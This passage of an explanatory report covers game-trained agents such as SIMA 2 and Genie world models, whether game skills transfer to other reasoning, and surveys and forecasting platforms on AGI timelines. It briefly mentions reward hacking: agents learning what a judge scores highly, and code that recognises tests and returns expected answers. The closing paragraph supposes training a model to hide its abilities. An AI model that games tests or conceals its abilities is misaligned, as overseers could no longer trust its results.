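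AdA can pick up new tasks in minutes, but only after long training. Its main version trained for 100 billion steps, equivalent to between 105 and 420 years of play at normal speed, depending on whether skipped frames are counted. The first AlphaStar agents trained for a similar amount of time but learned only one game. AdA's results are good evidence that a wide enough range of games can produce an agent that learns quickly. However, the new tasks all had the same kinds of objects, controls and physics as the training tasks. AdA also reads its goals in XLand's own notation, so it couldn't attempt an ordinary video game.

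### SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) moved to commercial games with SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions. SIMA looks at the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would, so it needs no special interface for a new game. It learned more than 600 skills, such as "climb the ladder" and "open the map". But its vocabulary was limited to the words in its game recordings, and it often failed in unfamiliar situations.

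Its successor, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model Gemini. The team trained it to write key presses and mouse movements as text, which other software carries out. Most of the training data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so every recorded action had a stated purpose. The team added a smaller set of examples in which Gemini had written the reasoning behind the player's actions. The team then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks where software could check the result, for instance by reading a message on the screen.

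SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games it had trained on, and came close to experienced human players. For a harder test, the team used two games it had kept out of training, the 2024 Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft, where it tested 50 types of task. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first SIMA's in both. In Minecraft, the first SIMA completed only two of the 50 types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26.

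People who had played other video games, but never these two, succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team concludes that its agent is approaching the level of a person playing these games for the first time. The team points out that this comparison covers a very short period, because a person stops being a beginner after two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a short memory and can't learn like that while it plays. When people failed, they tended to run out of time, while the agent tended to search in the wrong places.

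SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of a third unfamiliar game, The Gunk. A person told it what to do at each stage, so this shows that it can follow instructions in a new game but not that it can work out what the game is about. This test is much easier than ARC-AGI-3, where nobody tells the player the goal, though SIMA 2 has to handle a moving 3D scene.

### Learning from its own attempts

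SIMA 2 can also improve in a new game without further human recordings. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current scene. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on these scored attempts and repeats the cycle. The Gemini models therefore set the goals and judge the results, which people usually do when a game has no clear score.

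The team tried this in ASKA, where SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played the game for hours. However, the same kind of Gemini judge supplied both the training reward and these scores, so part of the improvement could come from learning what the judge scores highly. In a separate, more convincing test, a person guided the agent through the game's early stages. The version that had trained on its own attempts got much further than the original, building a shelter within an hour.

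In its 2025 announcement of SIMA 2, Google DeepMind calls the agent "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence". The company also says the agent's remaining weaknesses include long tasks with many steps, precise control and understanding complicated 3D scenes.

### How a generated world works

Commercial games are limited in number, and each takes years to make. Google DeepMind's Genie models can instead generate new worlds from a description, whereas MuZero and Dreamer learn world models of games that already exist.

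An ordinary video game stores the position of every wall and door and draws the picture from that record. The Decoder explains that Genie 3 instead generates the world directly from the text and the user's actions, without a 3D model to start from. If a user asks for a mountain village and presses the key to walk forward, the model predicts the next image from the description, the images it has produced so far and the key press. It then adds that image to the history and predicts another, repeating this 24 times a second, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3*.

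If the user turns away from a red door and later turns back, the door should still be red. The model can only get the door's color from earlier images, and one minute of play contains 1,440 of them. Small mistakes also build up, because the model bases each new image on earlier ones, including those it got slightly wrong.

How long a world stays consistent is therefore a basic measure of progress, and the published figures don't quite agree. Google DeepMind (2024) claimed up to a minute for Genie 2. It described Genie 3, released in August 2025, as consistent for several minutes, but TechSpot reports that Google later told game developers in a talk that the scene loses consistency after around a minute. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* gives up to two minutes for Genie 4, which Google DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, and calls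 this double its predecessor's limit, which fits the lower figure for Genie 3.

Genie 4 adds sound and lets users change the scene by typing while it runs. It uses other Gemini models to plan events and help keep the scene coherent. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *Genie 4* that details still drift, that the model can't accurately simulate interactions among several independent agents, and that a session can last only a few minutes.

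These limits matter for training. XLand got much of its variety from other players, and Genie 4 handles other players poorly. A world that lasts two minutes is long enough for AdA's trials of up to 40 seconds, but far too short for practising a long strategy or role-playing game.

### Agents in generated worlds, and the claims about AGI

The main published example of an agent learning inside Genie is SIMA 2. The SIMA Team generated realistic city scenes with Genie 3 and gave the agent tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The agent trained on its own attempts, again with Gemini as the judge, and its scores rose on nearly all the tasks, often by 25 points or more. The team then gave it tasks such as walking to a red mushroom in natural landscapes, where it had not trained, and it did better than the original agent on most of them. Most of these tasks involve finding and reaching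 something, so the experiment shows transfer of one skill from one kind of scenery to another. The SIMA Team calls it a preliminary example, which seems right.

Google DeepMind has not reported a comparable result for Genie 4. It lists training agents like SIMA as one of the model's future applications. In the company's one robotics example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task, and Genie 4 generates a simulation of a robot following it. This could be a useful way to rehearse a plan, but the example does not show that a real robot performs better afterwards.

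When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Genie 3, it called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they let agents train in an unlimited range of environments. The company used almost the same words for Genie 4. This argument extends the reasoning behind XLand, where more varied tasks produced a better learner. It also fits the prediction in "Reward Is Enough" that general intelligence needs an environment about as rich as the natural world.

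In the TechRadar opinion piece *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*, Eric Hal Schwartz objects that generating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one. The more practical worry for training is that an agent learns whatever its world rewards, so if a generated cup sometimes passes through a table, the agent can learn to rely on that. XLand's physics was crude but consistent, whereas Genie's looks realistic but can drift. Unlimited worlds also don't help much if they all share the same mistakes.

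### Experiments on transfer from games to other reasoning

The tests described so far all took place in other games or simulations. A few experiments have tested whether training on games makes a model better at something else entirely, usually mathematics. Researchers test a language model on questions unrelated to games, train it by reinforcement learning on games alone, and then test it again.

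*Play to Generalize* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images on simple games such as Snake. The model then scored a few percentage points higher on visual mathematics questions, although its training had contained no equations or worked solutions. *Game-RL* (2025) used the code of 30 games to generate questions about game images, such as what will happen after a certain move. The code also supplied the answers, so nobody had to write them. A model of the same size trained on these questions gained about 2.3% on average across seven other tests of visual reasoning.

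In *SPIRAL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model with 4 billion parameters learned Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, by self-play. The paper first reported gains of 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, more than the model gained from imitating 25,000 expert games. It attributes the gains to habits the model picked up in poker that also help with mathematics, such as going through possible cases one at a time and calculating expected values.

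These are the most direct results in favour of the game route, and they are surprising enough to take seriously. However, they are small and come from models far below the frontier. The baseline is a bigger problem. Comparing a trained model with the untrained one shows that training helped, but not that the game was the reason. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) trained one of the Qwen models, the family used in all three experiments, on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Apparently the model could already do much of the mathematics, and almost any reinforcement learning on such problems led it to use that ability. Models from other families didn't show the same effect. A game experiment would be much stronger if it included a control with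 random rewards and its results held across several model families.

SIMA 2 provides evidence in the other direction. The SIMA Team compared it with the original Gemini model on three tests unrelated to games. The figures are changes relative to the original score, so a 10% fall would take a score from 50 to 45.

| Test | After imitating human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
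| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls this loss minor, but it seems larger than that in mathematics and science. It happened even though the team had mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the game data to protect these abilities. The result doesn't contradict the experiments with Snake and poker, because SIMA 2 mostly learned which keys to press, while the models in those experiments practised reasoning step by step in words. It does suggest that any transfer comes from the reasoning a game requires, and that practice at playing is not enough alone.

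### Robots and cars

The best-known case of transfer from simulation to a physical machine is a robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2019 to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the hand. The network trained only in simulation. Whenever it performed well, the software widened the range of conditions, such as the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers. The real world was then one more variation, and the network seemed to use its memory to adjust while handling the cube, much as AdA later adjusted to hidden rules. The real hand finished the cube in about 60% of attempts from an easier scramble and 20% from the hardest.

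This shows that training under a wide range of conditions can help a skill transfer from a simulator to the real world. But the simulator contained the same hand, cube and task, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether playing Valheim or No Man's Sky would help a robot clear a dinner table. The SIMA Team hopes its agent's skills in navigation and tool use will transfer to robots, and regards the results in Genie's realistic scenes as a first sign of this. The agent has not controlled a robot in any published test.

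The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports, citing Wikipedia, that the robotaxi company Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator. This doesn't show how much better the cars drive because of the simulator, though a company with cars on public roads presumably has good reasons for such a choice.

### The rival route through text

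Games hardly feature in another account of how AI became more general. In this account, language models first acquired broad abilities from text, and developers then added reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. In the best-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained this way, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a difficult mathematics competition. That gain is far larger than any from training on Snake or poker, but the comparison is unfair because practising mathematics is the most direct way to get better at it.

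SIMA fits this account rather well. Both versions trained on many games, but SIMA 2 performed much better in new ones, and the SIMA Team attributes much of this to Gemini's existing knowledge. When a user asks SIMA 2 to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it infers that it should look for a red house. It also follows instructions in French or in emojis, though all its game training was in English. The knowledge behind these abilities did not come from games. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the language model. Ouyang and colleagues similarly found, in tests on browser games, that game-playing agents largely inherit the strengths and weaknesses of their underlying models.

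The same research shows that text alone was not enough. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro only 7.0%, even after the team worked hard on the instructions. A model that can describe how to chop down a tree may still be unable to walk up to one and do it. AdA is also evidence against explaining these abilities by text alone, because it learned to experiment and adapt without reading anything, though only in XLand.

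GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, has the strongest result so far on unseen games. OpenAI is not known to have trained it on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If it had no such training, its skills transferred mainly from language and code to games, the reverse of what we would expect if games were the route to general AI.

### Programming as a game

Togelius and his colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two accounts by describing programming as a kind of game. The state is a folder of code with a failing test, and the actions are edits and commands. After each action, the computer runs the program and shows the result, and the model gets a reward when all the tests pass. It can make thousands of attempts in parallel, as AlphaStar played thousands of matches. Like an Atari agent that never serves in Tennis, it can also exploit the reward without solving the problem, for example by writing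 code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

If programming counts as a game, games have already helped make AI more general. Coding models learn from a clear score, as the Atari agents did, so their success shows that the people who spent the 2010s on games were right, at least about the method.

It supports the idea that AI should learn from games such as StarCraft or Minecraft much less. Unlike those games, programming comes with a huge amount of published code and discussion of how it works, so a model starts its practice with a great deal of knowledge. Code is also useful in its own right. A company can sell a model that programs well even if the skill transfers to nothing else, but a model that is good at StarCraft is worth little unless that skill transfers. A model that can program can also build tools for other problems, as Astra did when it wrote a route-finder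 in the middle of a maze game.

Calling programming a game also makes the word too broad. If any task with rules and a score is a game, then so are mathematics, chemistry simulations and much office software, and the claim that games lead to AGI comes close to saying that AI learns from feedback. Only the narrower claim, about games that people play for fun, could be wrong, and under that claim programming is mostly an alternative route to AGI. The dispute over whether skill at tasks with a clear score carries over to work without one affects both routes.

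Video games may still teach skills that code does not, such as following a moving scene, judging distances and acting at the right moment. Gemini's results of 3.2% and 7.0% suggest that models don't learn these skills from text and code. An AI built to write software or prove theorems probably doesn't need them. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes an athlete's physical intelligence, so developers who accept it have more reason to train agents in games and generated worlds, unless recordings from real robots turn out to teach the same skills better.

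## Surveys of AI researchers, experts and superforecasters

The most direct way to estimate when AGI could arrive is to ask people who work in the field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel that also includes superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

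The answers are informed guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that experts have no track record of predicting AGI in particular, so nobody can check their accuracy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says respondents disagree so widely that they must be fairly inaccurate on average, though their combined forecast could still be good.

### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

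AI Impacts sends its surveys to everyone who has published in a set of leading venues and whose address it can find, so its list includes both famous professors and students who have co-authored a single paper. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, which brought the list to about 20,000 people.

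AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because a mention of danger might have attracted people who worry about it. AI Impacts also pays respondents, typically $50, and sends many reminders. In 2023, 15% of the people it contacted took part. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for a list this long was only about 10%. The rate fell to 10% in December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

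The survey software randomly assigns each respondent only some of the questions, and often one of several wordings of the same question. If two large groups that saw different wordings give very different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason, because the groups were formed at random.

### From three answers to one curve

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks respondents to ignore aspects of tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. It also asks them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

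Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities wording, which asks how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years wording, which asks for the chance of HLMI within certain periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The fixed-years wording produces later dates, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, although someone with a clear forecast would describe the same curve either way. Perhaps people without a firm view give a small percentage when asked about a near year, but give a fairly near year when asked for a date.

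AI Impacts fits a full curve to each respondent's three points, using a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with an adjustable shape and width. It then averages the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the typical answer, as an example with three invented respondents shows.

| Chance of HLMI by | 2035 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
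| Respondent A | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Respondent B | 25% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Respondent C | 1% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 29% | 44% | 55% | 70% |

Respondent B is in the middle, with a 50% date of 2045. The average reaches 50% only in about 2053 because C's very low probabilities lower it. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had a similar gap. Its median respondent expected a 50% chance of full automation of labour after 100 years, but the combined curve reached 50% only after about 120. Part of that gap may come from the fixed-years answers, which the combined curve also includes.

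The method cannot represent an answer of "never", because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. It therefore treats a researcher who thinks machines will never do every task as someone who expects it extremely late. This hardly affects a 50% date in the 2040s, but it makes the curve hard to trust for much later dates.

### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every edition of the survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' report on the 2024 edition, has a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought".

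| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Respondents expected HLMI in 45 years in the first survey and in 18 years in the latest. The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though sources differ by a year on the HLMI date for 2022. The release of ChatGPT between those two surveys is the obvious explanation, but AI Impacts also widened its list from two venues to six, so some of the shift may reflect different respondents rather than changed minds.

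The respondents in the last column were asked a different question. It defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and labour as fully automated when this is true of every occupation. Again, only feasibility counts. Respondents put full automation later than HLMI, by 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in the 2024 survey. This is surprising because a job seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

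Each person answered only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The blogger Zvi nevertheless discussed the 2023 results in *AI Impacts Survey* under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People given the occupation question start by estimating dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and considering real cases may make them more cautious. Respondents are told to assume that science continues undisrupted only in the HLMI question. Some people may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may give the date when employers would replace their staff, despite the instructions.

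The effect of real cases seems the most likely of these explanations, since people can easily agree that machines will one day do "every task" without picturing any of them. But the surveys can't show which explanation is right, or which of the two dates is closer to the truth.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pools the 2023 answers to both questions to deal with the gap between them. The combined curve gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather publish that range than a single median year such as 2047, which is easier to quote but doesn't show how much the result depends on the question.

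### Missing researchers and old answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. If many sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey over-represents people who take very advanced AI seriously, who may well expect it sooner than sceptics do.

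AI Impacts has some evidence that such refusals are uncommon. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end. These figures don't include people who ignored the invitation. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who didn't want to take part why, but only twelve replied. Two of them objected to the likely consequences of the research, such as more support for slowing AI down. Twelve replies are far too few to represent tens of thousands of people.

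Some known gaps in the sample bias the forecast in the opposite direction. People who earned their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond in 2023 as the average person on the list, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a fully representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74.

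Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also under-represented, because their employers now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical that automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Surveying more company researchers would probably bring the forecast dates forward, although those whose shares gain value from the prospect of AGI aren't neutral judges of when it will arrive.

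As far as anyone can measure, these biases are small compared with the 56- or 69-year gap that comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks. The age of the answers may be a bigger problem. The 2042 date comes from researchers who answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026, according to Portfolio. DeepSeek reported its R1-Zero results a month after the researchers answered, and GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out 21 months after. Some respondents would surely give a different date now, and the trend across the four editions suggests an earlier one.

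### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) produces results much faster. Its members include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, as well as superforecasters and the public. They have answered a new set of questions roughly every month since 2025.

The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether a shift in the average forecast comes from people changing their minds or from a change in who responded. In mid-2025 and again the following spring, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both increases are modest given how much AI improved over those nine months.

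LEAP asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by performance in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
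- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page describes AGI as a system that beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Quoting the footnote instead of the main text therefore makes the standard sound higher. The main definition is easier to meet than HLMI in that it excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. It is harder to meet in that the system has to be on the market, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible.

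Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's members will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast when this will happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, on that assumption, a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition on which the forecasts depend. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80%, the probability that the condition holds, gives the unconditional probability.

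| By the end of | Expert forecast if the panel ever agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore give AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065 and seven years after the date in the headlines. Superforecasters give AGI a roughly 40% chance of arriving by 2047.

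The multiplication is only approximate because the two medians may come from different people. Three invented panellists show the problem.

| Panellist | Chance of agreement before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median panellist puts the overall chance at only 28.5%. The two figures would match if the panellists ranked in the same order in both columns, with the most confident person also expecting the earliest date, and so on down the list. Real panellists probably follow that pattern to some extent, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

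The date is also a forecast of what the panel will think. A member who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for ten years should answer 2045. The institute itself has misreported the answers to a question of this kind. For its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts predicted what share of panellists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference. Someone sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks directly for the probability of a majority.

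Individual forecasts vary widely around the medians. When LEAP asked in 2025 how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. The first report attributes about half of the spread in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

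The superforecasters have a proven record, and their date for AGI is only three years earlier than the experts'. This closeness is mildly reassuring, but they earned their record mostly on questions that resolved within about a year, and their skill may not extend to a question about 2047. Monthly surveys can also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

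### Whether current methods are enough

In an AAAI survey published in March 2025, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would succeed in producing AGI. The survey appeared in the report of the association's presidential panel on the future of AI research, and most of its 475 respondents worked at universities. Journalists and critics of the AI industry often quote it as evidence that researchers doubt AGI will come soon, but the question was about a method and contained no date.

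The result shows widespread doubt that more data and computing power would be enough to reach AGI without new ideas. It doesn't show that 76% thought AGI was impossible or distant, because a respondent could have expected the missing ideas within a few years. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague. One researcher might count reinforcement learning on mathematics and code as a current approach, while another might consider it a new idea.

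The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026 about how AGI might be built and when, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained to do. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it can't be built.

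These dates are far earlier than those from AI Impacts or LEAP, but the poll is more recent and its definition is much looser, since it doesn't require the system to do every task or every job. Its 103 respondents are also too few to represent the field, particularly if they were the people most interested in the subject.

The same poll found that 52.4% believe AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% think that AGI exists or is at most five years away, at least 18% must hold both views. Unless some of them contradicted themselves by saying that AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, they expect the breakthrough within five years. A researcher who rejects scaling as a route to AGI may therefore expect AGI earlier than a colleague who believes in scaling.

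## Forecasting platforms and the dates given by named forecasters

AI Impacts published its latest survey answers 21 months after collecting them. On a forecasting platform, people can change their answers at any time, so the combined date can shift within days of a new model's release. The best-known AGI dates of this kind come from Metaculus, which anyone can join. A forecaster moves sliders to spread probability over future dates, and earns points if the forecast turns out well. Metaculus combines the individual curves into one, called the Community Prediction, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The headline date is the median of that curve.

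Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters are well ahead of the Community Prediction, and that AI forecasters were getting close to it by May 2026. That ranking depends on questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about AGI forecasts. Users' reasons are also less impressive than their forecasts. In October 2025, the most popular "key factor" on one AGI question was a Chinese war with Taiwan, listed as making AI arrive earlier. Another popular factor, apparently a joke, was an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

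### The "weakly general" question

Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users in January 2020, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. An earlier title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, did not include "weakly". To qualify, a single system has to meet four criteria, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person.

| Requirement | What it tests | What it leaves out |
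|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver prize | Passing for a person in conversation with a suspicious judge | Useful work |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Common sense about what a word refers to | Anything longer than a sentence or two |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths from images of the pages | School maths, and reading text and diagrams | Original or lengthy mathematics |
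| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Exploration, memory and speed of learning | Other games |

A typical Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system must work out that "it" means the trophy. The maths criterion is harder than the description suggests, since three quarters of students score below the 75th percentile.

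The game criterion is hard for a reinforcement learning agent to meet. MEME, the faster successor to Agent57, needed 390 million frames per game to pass the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. That is about 1,800 hours of play, or 18 times the 100-hour limit. The game criterion is the only one of the four that measures how quickly a system learns, which is what Chollet cares about. But it restricts only what the system sees during play, and a language model's training data may include maps and walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, which came out in 1984.

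Metaculus also requires the system to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of four specialist programs. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on a maths problem, for example, or identify objects while it plays. It is unclear whether a frontier model inside a harness counts as one system.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that it could meet the criteria. The question's author and two AI experts vote on any dispute. The official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be long before any vote.

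### The stronger question

The second Metaculus question asks about the first "general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces its criteria in full. (Manifold is a prediction market where people bet with play money.)

| Requirement | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to unmask the machine | Keeping up a convincing conversation under pressure | Work that takes days or weeks |
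| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions | Dexterity and following a long procedure | Moving around, and coping with an unfamiliar home or workplace |
| Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large question-and-answer test | Broad academic knowledge | Producing new knowledge |
| Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming test at the first attempt | Writing short programs | Maintaining a large software project |

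The criteria describe these tasks only as ones that "at least some humans" could complete, and it is doubtful that any one person could complete all four. Assembling the model car is the only physical task in either question. An AI could do all office work and still fail the test because it couldn't control a robot hand well enough to assemble the car. Another AI could pass without being able to learn a job over several weeks or invent a theory of physics, which Hassabis's definition of AGI requires. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that its author would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI, though only seven people had traded on it.

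A third question shows how much the physical task may matter. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months. Adding this to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the stronger AGI question. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but these forecasters seem to expect a superintelligent AI at about the same time as one that can build a model car.

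### Why the weak date moved later

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* gives the first three dates in this table, and the rest are from Metaculus itself.

| When people made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| 2022 | October 2042 | |
| 2023 | January 2026 | |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
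| November 2025 | November 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the Metaculus median for weak AGI moved 16 months later, although models improved a great deal. The passing of time alone could have moved it even further, so the shift doesn't necessarily reflect growing pessimism. In August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance of weak AGI by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. By late July 2026, between 35% and 40% of that probability was on dates that had already passed. A forecaster who had learned only that the system hadn't arrived would drop that share and rescale the rest. The new median would be the date by which the August 2025 forecast gave about a 69% chance, probably in the first half of 2029.

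The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028, so the news about AI had, if anything, moved the date earlier. The calculation is rough, partly because the official date can be earlier than the vote, so a date that has passed is not entirely ruled out.

Passing time explains much less of the change in the stronger question, whose median date slipped by 11 months in autumn 2025 alone. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* gives one reason for the more cautious mood that year. Developers had made models much better by letting them think for longer, but the gain was partly a one-off. Going from no thinking time to one minute was feasible, but the world doesn't have enough chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes for every ordinary question.

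The weak question's criteria may also push its forecast date later. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A better model isn't necessarily better at passing for a person. Judges can ask for something that a commercial model refuses to do, or notice that it knows far more than a person would. To win, a developer might have to train a model to hide its abilities, and there is little demand for such a model.

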